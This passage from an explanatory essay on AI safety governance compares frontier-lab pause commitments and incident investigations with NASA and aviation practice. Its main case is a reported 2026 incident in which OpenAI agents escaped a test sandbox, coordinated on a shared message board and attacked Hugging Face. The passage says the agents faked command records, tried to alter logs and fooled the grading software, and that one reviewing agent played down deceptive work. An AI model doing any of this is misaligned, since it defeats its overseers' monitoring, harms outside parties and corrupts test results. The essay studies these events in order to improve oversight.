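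OpenAI was vaguer about restarting. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned run was on hold while it established "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and two days later it restarted the run. Requiring more evidence put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. But OpenAI had not said publicly what evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own standard.

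A strict default is easiest to keep when stopping causes little disruption. Holding back a finished model for months is far more disruptive than pausing an evaluation for an afternoon, so the pressure to reinterpret the rule is greater.

### What advance commitments cost

Some halts will be false alarms. In the first section's example, a warning sign has a 65% chance of appearing in any month if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not, and the danger is initially 10% likely. An official who promises to halt the programme if signs appear in ten or more of the next 15 months will halt 56% of the time if the danger is real and 15% of the time if it is not. Because the danger is unlikely to begin with, about seven in ten halts will be false alarms. That may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but a manager who has already stopped work for two false alarms will find it hard to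 stop a third time.

Companies also have to set thresholds before they understand the systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company deliberately left the later safety levels undefined because specifying safeguards for models several generations away was difficult. People generally took those levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders now see a reasonable chance that its models will reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it by a similar amount.

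He thinks ambitious targets work best when they are achievable. His best evidence is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers from a model. The defence required many departments to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the original policy. This is an insider's judgment, but it suggests that a commitment can be useful even if its maker might later abandon it. However, Anthropic derived its old targets from what would make the risk low, and a target chosen because the company can meet it offers no assurance that the risk will be low.

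Severe consequences can corrupt the evidence as well. Anthropic knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could force the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI accepts that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the consequence, but it could have kept it and let somebody else judge the tests.

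Finally, voluntary promises bind only the companies careful enough to make them. Karnofsky's 2024 paper therefore allowed an escape clause that let a developer stop complying if a rival that made no such promises was close to building a more capable model. METR's stricter version, which Karnofsky quotes in his 2026 post, required a developer to first exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer then had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong, because in the grey zone such a declaration would probably look like a false alarm.

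Some readers thought this made the promise meaningless. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes and had put his hopes in regulation rather than voluntary pauses. His 2024 paper partly supports him, since it stated that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. But its basic definition promised a delay "if needed" and did not mention rivals, so readers had good reason to take the promise as unconditional.

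### Rules for changing the rules

Some thresholds will turn out to be wrong, so companies need a way to correct them that does not also allow changes made for convenience. As Karnofsky puts it, it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

Companies already have procedures for revising their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 developers' policies as of that December. At Anthropic, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company promised to publish the new text and a log of the changes before they took effect. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviewed proposed changes and made recommendations. Magic, a coding company, reserved the right to raise its threshold with its board's approval and advice from outside experts. None of the procedures METR quotes gave an outsider a veto.

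Publishing changes and the reasons for them is the easiest safeguard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a change log outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are now expected to log how and why they changed their frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

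California's deadline would allow a company to loosen a limit, release a model the next week and explain the change two weeks later. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a release that complies with the loosened framework would not be a violation.

A waiting period would close the gap. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change that members of Congress make to their own pay takes effect only after the next House election. An AI company could similarly promise that a looser threshold will apply only 90 days after publication. If it launches a model about every eight weeks, the launch that prompted the change would usually happen under the old rule. The delay would do little harm to an honest correction, which will still be correct three months later, but it would remove most of the benefit of loosening a threshold to get one model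 released. Stricter rules could take effect at once.

A company could also promise not to loosen a threshold once its tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached it. This would probably have blocked Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, two weeks after the company reported growing difficulty in ruling out its threshold for AI research. Karnofsky defends the timing by saying that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. That is a good argument for changing early, which the rule would still allow.

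A better objection is that a threshold's flaws often become visible only when a model comes close to it. Anthropic learned how little its biology tests proved only after its models began to pass them. A flat ban on late changes would lock in such mistakes. One solution is to allow a late change only if somebody outside the company agrees that the reason is new information about the test or the danger. OpenAI's reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, that many of its questions were faulty, would qualify. Of Anthropic's reasons in February, ambiguous tests would qualify, but careless rivals and slow governments would not, because they have no bearing on whether a threshold is in the right place.

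Whether it does any good for one company to stop alone may still depend on its rivals. A company that goes ahead because of them could keep its threshold and record an exception, as METR's escape clause required. The original standard would stay visible, and the company would have to defend each departure from it. This works only if exceptions stay rare, and Mulloy's waivers for the shuttle's boosters did not stay rare.

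## Independent authority, protected dissent and outside investigation

Lawrence Mulloy could waive the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters because he had imposed it himself. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. Several industries have tried to separate those two jobs, or to make sure someone with no stake in the schedule hears about safety problems.

### A separate authority over standards

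The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could grant waivers to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In October 2002, the managers who downgraded the foam loss to an "action" had a launch date to meet. Under the Board's design, they would have needed the authority's agreement.

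NASA set up a version of this in early 2005, when the chief engineer at headquarters issued warrants giving senior specialists control of the standards in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that spring, soon moved the authority to the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with a separate line for safety and later one for crew health. This put decisions closer to the engineers who understood the hardware, but also under centre directors, whose centres had an interest in the programmes. Under NASA's later rules, a programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority can appeal, and may go ahead in the meantime after telling the next level up.

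The new system faced a hard case in June 2006, at the readiness review for Discovery. NASA had found that foam from some small ramps on the tank could break off and might destroy an orbiter. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching, but Griffin overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the heat shield, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue, so NASA was risking the vehicle and not the crew. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that reasoning and did not appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

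The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right to launch in 2006. But he was accountable for the launch, heard the objection from two senior officials, and gave a reason for overruling them that other people could examine. Before Challenger, the officials who could have stopped the launch never heard the engineers' objections.

The shuttle's safety record is too short to show whether the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed. If nothing had improved, there would still have been about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row.

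AI developers have parts of this design. Since 2024 OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers for some reports. But the July incident began in a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the staff on call decided on 27 June that the test could continue. An authority that only reviews releases would not have been consulted about that decision. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt work without being overruled by the managers responsible for the deadline. No leading developer is known to have given anyone that power over internal tests.

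### Reports without blame

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. When a pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report, NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove everything that could identify the person and send back the slip with the person's name on it. If the FAA later discovers the mistake, it normally waives the penalty, provided that the mistake was unintentional and the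 person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA can warn the FAA, airlines and airports about a hazard, but it cannot order anybody to fix it.

The system has collected more than two million reports. It addresses structural secrecy by letting people send warnings without going through their managers. Its weakness is that reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports cannot show how often something happens. Reports of runway mix-ups might rise because mix-ups have become more common or because pilots have become more willing to report them.

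AI has no equivalent. METR came closest in May 2026 with its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report drew on internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the companies took part voluntarily, and an engineer who saw something alarming could not submit it directly.

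Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the aviation system, but it would need changes. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them. Because AI researchers mainly fear their employers, the employers would have to make that promise, or a law would have to stop them from punishing researchers. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because only a handful of people may know that a particular agent escaped from a particular test, while thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft.

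### Learning from the wrong near misses

Collecting reports only helps if somebody learns from them. In a 2016 study, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether US airlines became safer after different kinds of event, comparing each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

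Near misses that alarm no one may have the same causes as frightening ones. When agents crashed one of OpenAI's servers on 4 July, the crash looked like a server fault, and the tests resumed. A rule requiring an investigation after every escape, however unremarkable, would address such cases better than asking staff to report whatever worries them.

Using laboratory experiments and NASA's records, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Edward Rogers found that people recognized near misses more readily when the organization stressed safety or the importance of the project. Managers can do this easily, but they also send other messages. NASA's staff, for example, had a screen saver that counted down to a deadline, and a few months of such reminders may undo the effect of a speech about safety.

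### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. In a 2001 experiment, she and her colleagues found that a genuine dissenter prompted more original thinking in groups than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In related work, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

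A likely reason is that everybody knows the advocate is playing a part, so the group can answer the arguments politely and feel that it has considered the other side. But these were small experiments with students, and without an appointed critic, a group often has no critic at all. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation.

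The psychologist Gary Klein proposed another method, the pre-mortem. Before a project starts, the team leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed disastrously and write down why. This makes doubts easier to voice because the leader has asked for them. Before the July test, the exercise might have begun: "It is August, and our agents have broken into another company. How did it happen?" The two employees who had emailed executives about unmonitored tests already knew part of the answer.

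The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the 1989 study behind that figure counted the reasons people gave without checking whether they were right. In a later experiment by Klein and two colleagues, students who did a pre-mortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who criticized it in other ways. Losing confidence is useful if the plan was poor, but the experiment did not show that the students then wrote a better one.

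None of these methods helps if the team hears the objection and does nothing. Roger Boisjoly gave NASA his real opinion the night before Challenger's launch, and the launch went ahead. Barkett and colleagues therefore propose that a company record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to somebody outside the management chain that wants to proceed. OpenAI's executives did reply to the two employees, saying the tests had to move fast, but under this rule someone with no stake in the release would also have read the warning and the reply.

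### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

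The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to study the July incident, and Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

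Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the July incident. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

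Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a good reason to forbid private, disappearing messages about its unreleased models and still apply the rule most harshly to people whose messages embarrass it. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the messages contained, and if the messages have disappeared, perhaps nobody can. Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who hears from an outside investigator now has to consider that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders.

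The law gives such employees limited help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can act on them. Outside research groups are not on the list, so these protections would probably not cover a conversation with METR. Large developers must also offer staff an anonymous internal channel, which helps when leaders do not know about a problem but would not have helped the two employees whose warnings had already reached them.

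### Six days at OpenAI

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because it reasoned that the board could not properly investigate accidents while attached to an agency whose own work might be a cause. The NTSB cannot make rules or impose fines, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines lend it experts during an investigation but do not write the conclusions. Lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

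OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail:

| | NTSB, after an airline crash | METR and Redwood, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The law requires it | OpenAI invited them |
| Scope | The board decides, and can examine managers and regulators | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July |
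| Access | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Data that OpenAI supplied, and talks with nine of its researchers |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement |
| Control of the text | The board | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Money | Congress | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

The three investigators still learned important facts by reading messages and reasoning from agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible as set, and they were trying to fool the grading software. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command, apparently to test the technique.

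METR also acknowledged limits to its investigation. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. They had so much material that they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, a Sol agent played down a plainly deceptive submission to Hugging Face's code, and a second agent asked to check its work suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out.

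The seven agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, whether its planned fixes were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not cover the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the dates under review. These omissions matter most for understanding normalization of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established that foam broke the wing, but its most useful work was on why NASA had stopped worrying about foam.

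METR added that it depends on good relations with companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again, and said this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader said that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for NTSB-level access or a law to compel it. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they saw that the agents' cooperation began outside the data they had received. Others pointed out that OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and twice invited the team back when the data turned out to be incomplete. A limited inquiry was better than OpenAI's account alone, as long as readers don't mistake it for a full one.

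METR had already described a fuller version. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. The investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce what happened, interview staff and search the training data for anything that had encouraged the behaviour. Each investigation could take weeks or months.

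Anthropic's terms for outside review improved during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that METR worked only from the company's document for this review of the August report, and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. In October, it gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

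The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic still decides whether to allow an outside review.

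### What the law requires

Days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that none of the three state laws on frontier AI, in California, Illinois and New York, would have required OpenAI to report it. He is probably right, but the law is less clear than he made it sound.

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force in July, because the other two take effect at the start of 2027. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The July incident did not meet the definition, which covers a model that escapes control and kills or injures someone, stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

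The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. METR's later findings make this part harder to dismiss, because the agents faked records and tried to alter logs in a test designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law keeps such reports confidential.

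Illinois's SB 315 uses much the same definition as California's. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, was broader. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of mass harm. The July agents would easily have met the first half of that test. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it closer to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report.

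These definitions mostly depend on harm, so they tend to exclude near misses. The airline study suggests that this is a mistake, because events without obvious danger are the ones organizations fail to learn from on their own. A state could instead require a confidential report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment. The state would receive many trivial reports, as the aviation system does.

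The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and METR attributes about 5% of the activity to it. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Sol's part in the attack may therefore have been reportable in the EU, even if the rest was not.

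Audit requirements are rarer than reporting requirements. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California and New York do not require them. The European code calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. An audit against a framework that the company has loosened will provide little evidence of safety.

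### Capture, money and findings that nobody acts on

Boeing's 737 MAX was formally subject to independent oversight, but the FAA had left much of the certification to Boeing employees, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first meant MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, for rare situations, then gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In a 2016 company survey, before the two crashes that killed 346 people, 39% of the Boeing employees doing the delegated certification work said they felt undue pressure.

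In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does delegated work. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it gave part of that power back. Better work at Boeing may have justified the change, but it also resembles NASA's decision to move control of the shuttle back to Houston ten years after Challenger. The pressure to trust the company will keep growing as long as nothing goes wrong.

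AI evaluators face similar pressure. METR, for example, needs the companies' permission to see anything important. So far it has still published conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, and it refuses payment for its assessments. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or funding, but only a government could guarantee that access.

Public funding is also insecure. Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial accidents, much as the NTSB investigates crashes, but the board did not begin work until 1998. Several presidential budgets since 2017 have proposed abolishing it. An investigative agency with a small budget and no power to issue rules is easy to cut, particularly after a few years without a major accident.

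Even a well-funded, independent investigator can be ignored. More than four in five of the NTSB's recommendations are eventually adopted, but some take a very long time. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB urged railways to install automatic controls that could stop a train when the crew made a mistake. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

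In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* described agents escaping from test environments and covering their tracks. The report used information that OpenAI helped supply. Seven weeks later, OpenAI ran the hacking tests without its automated monitors.
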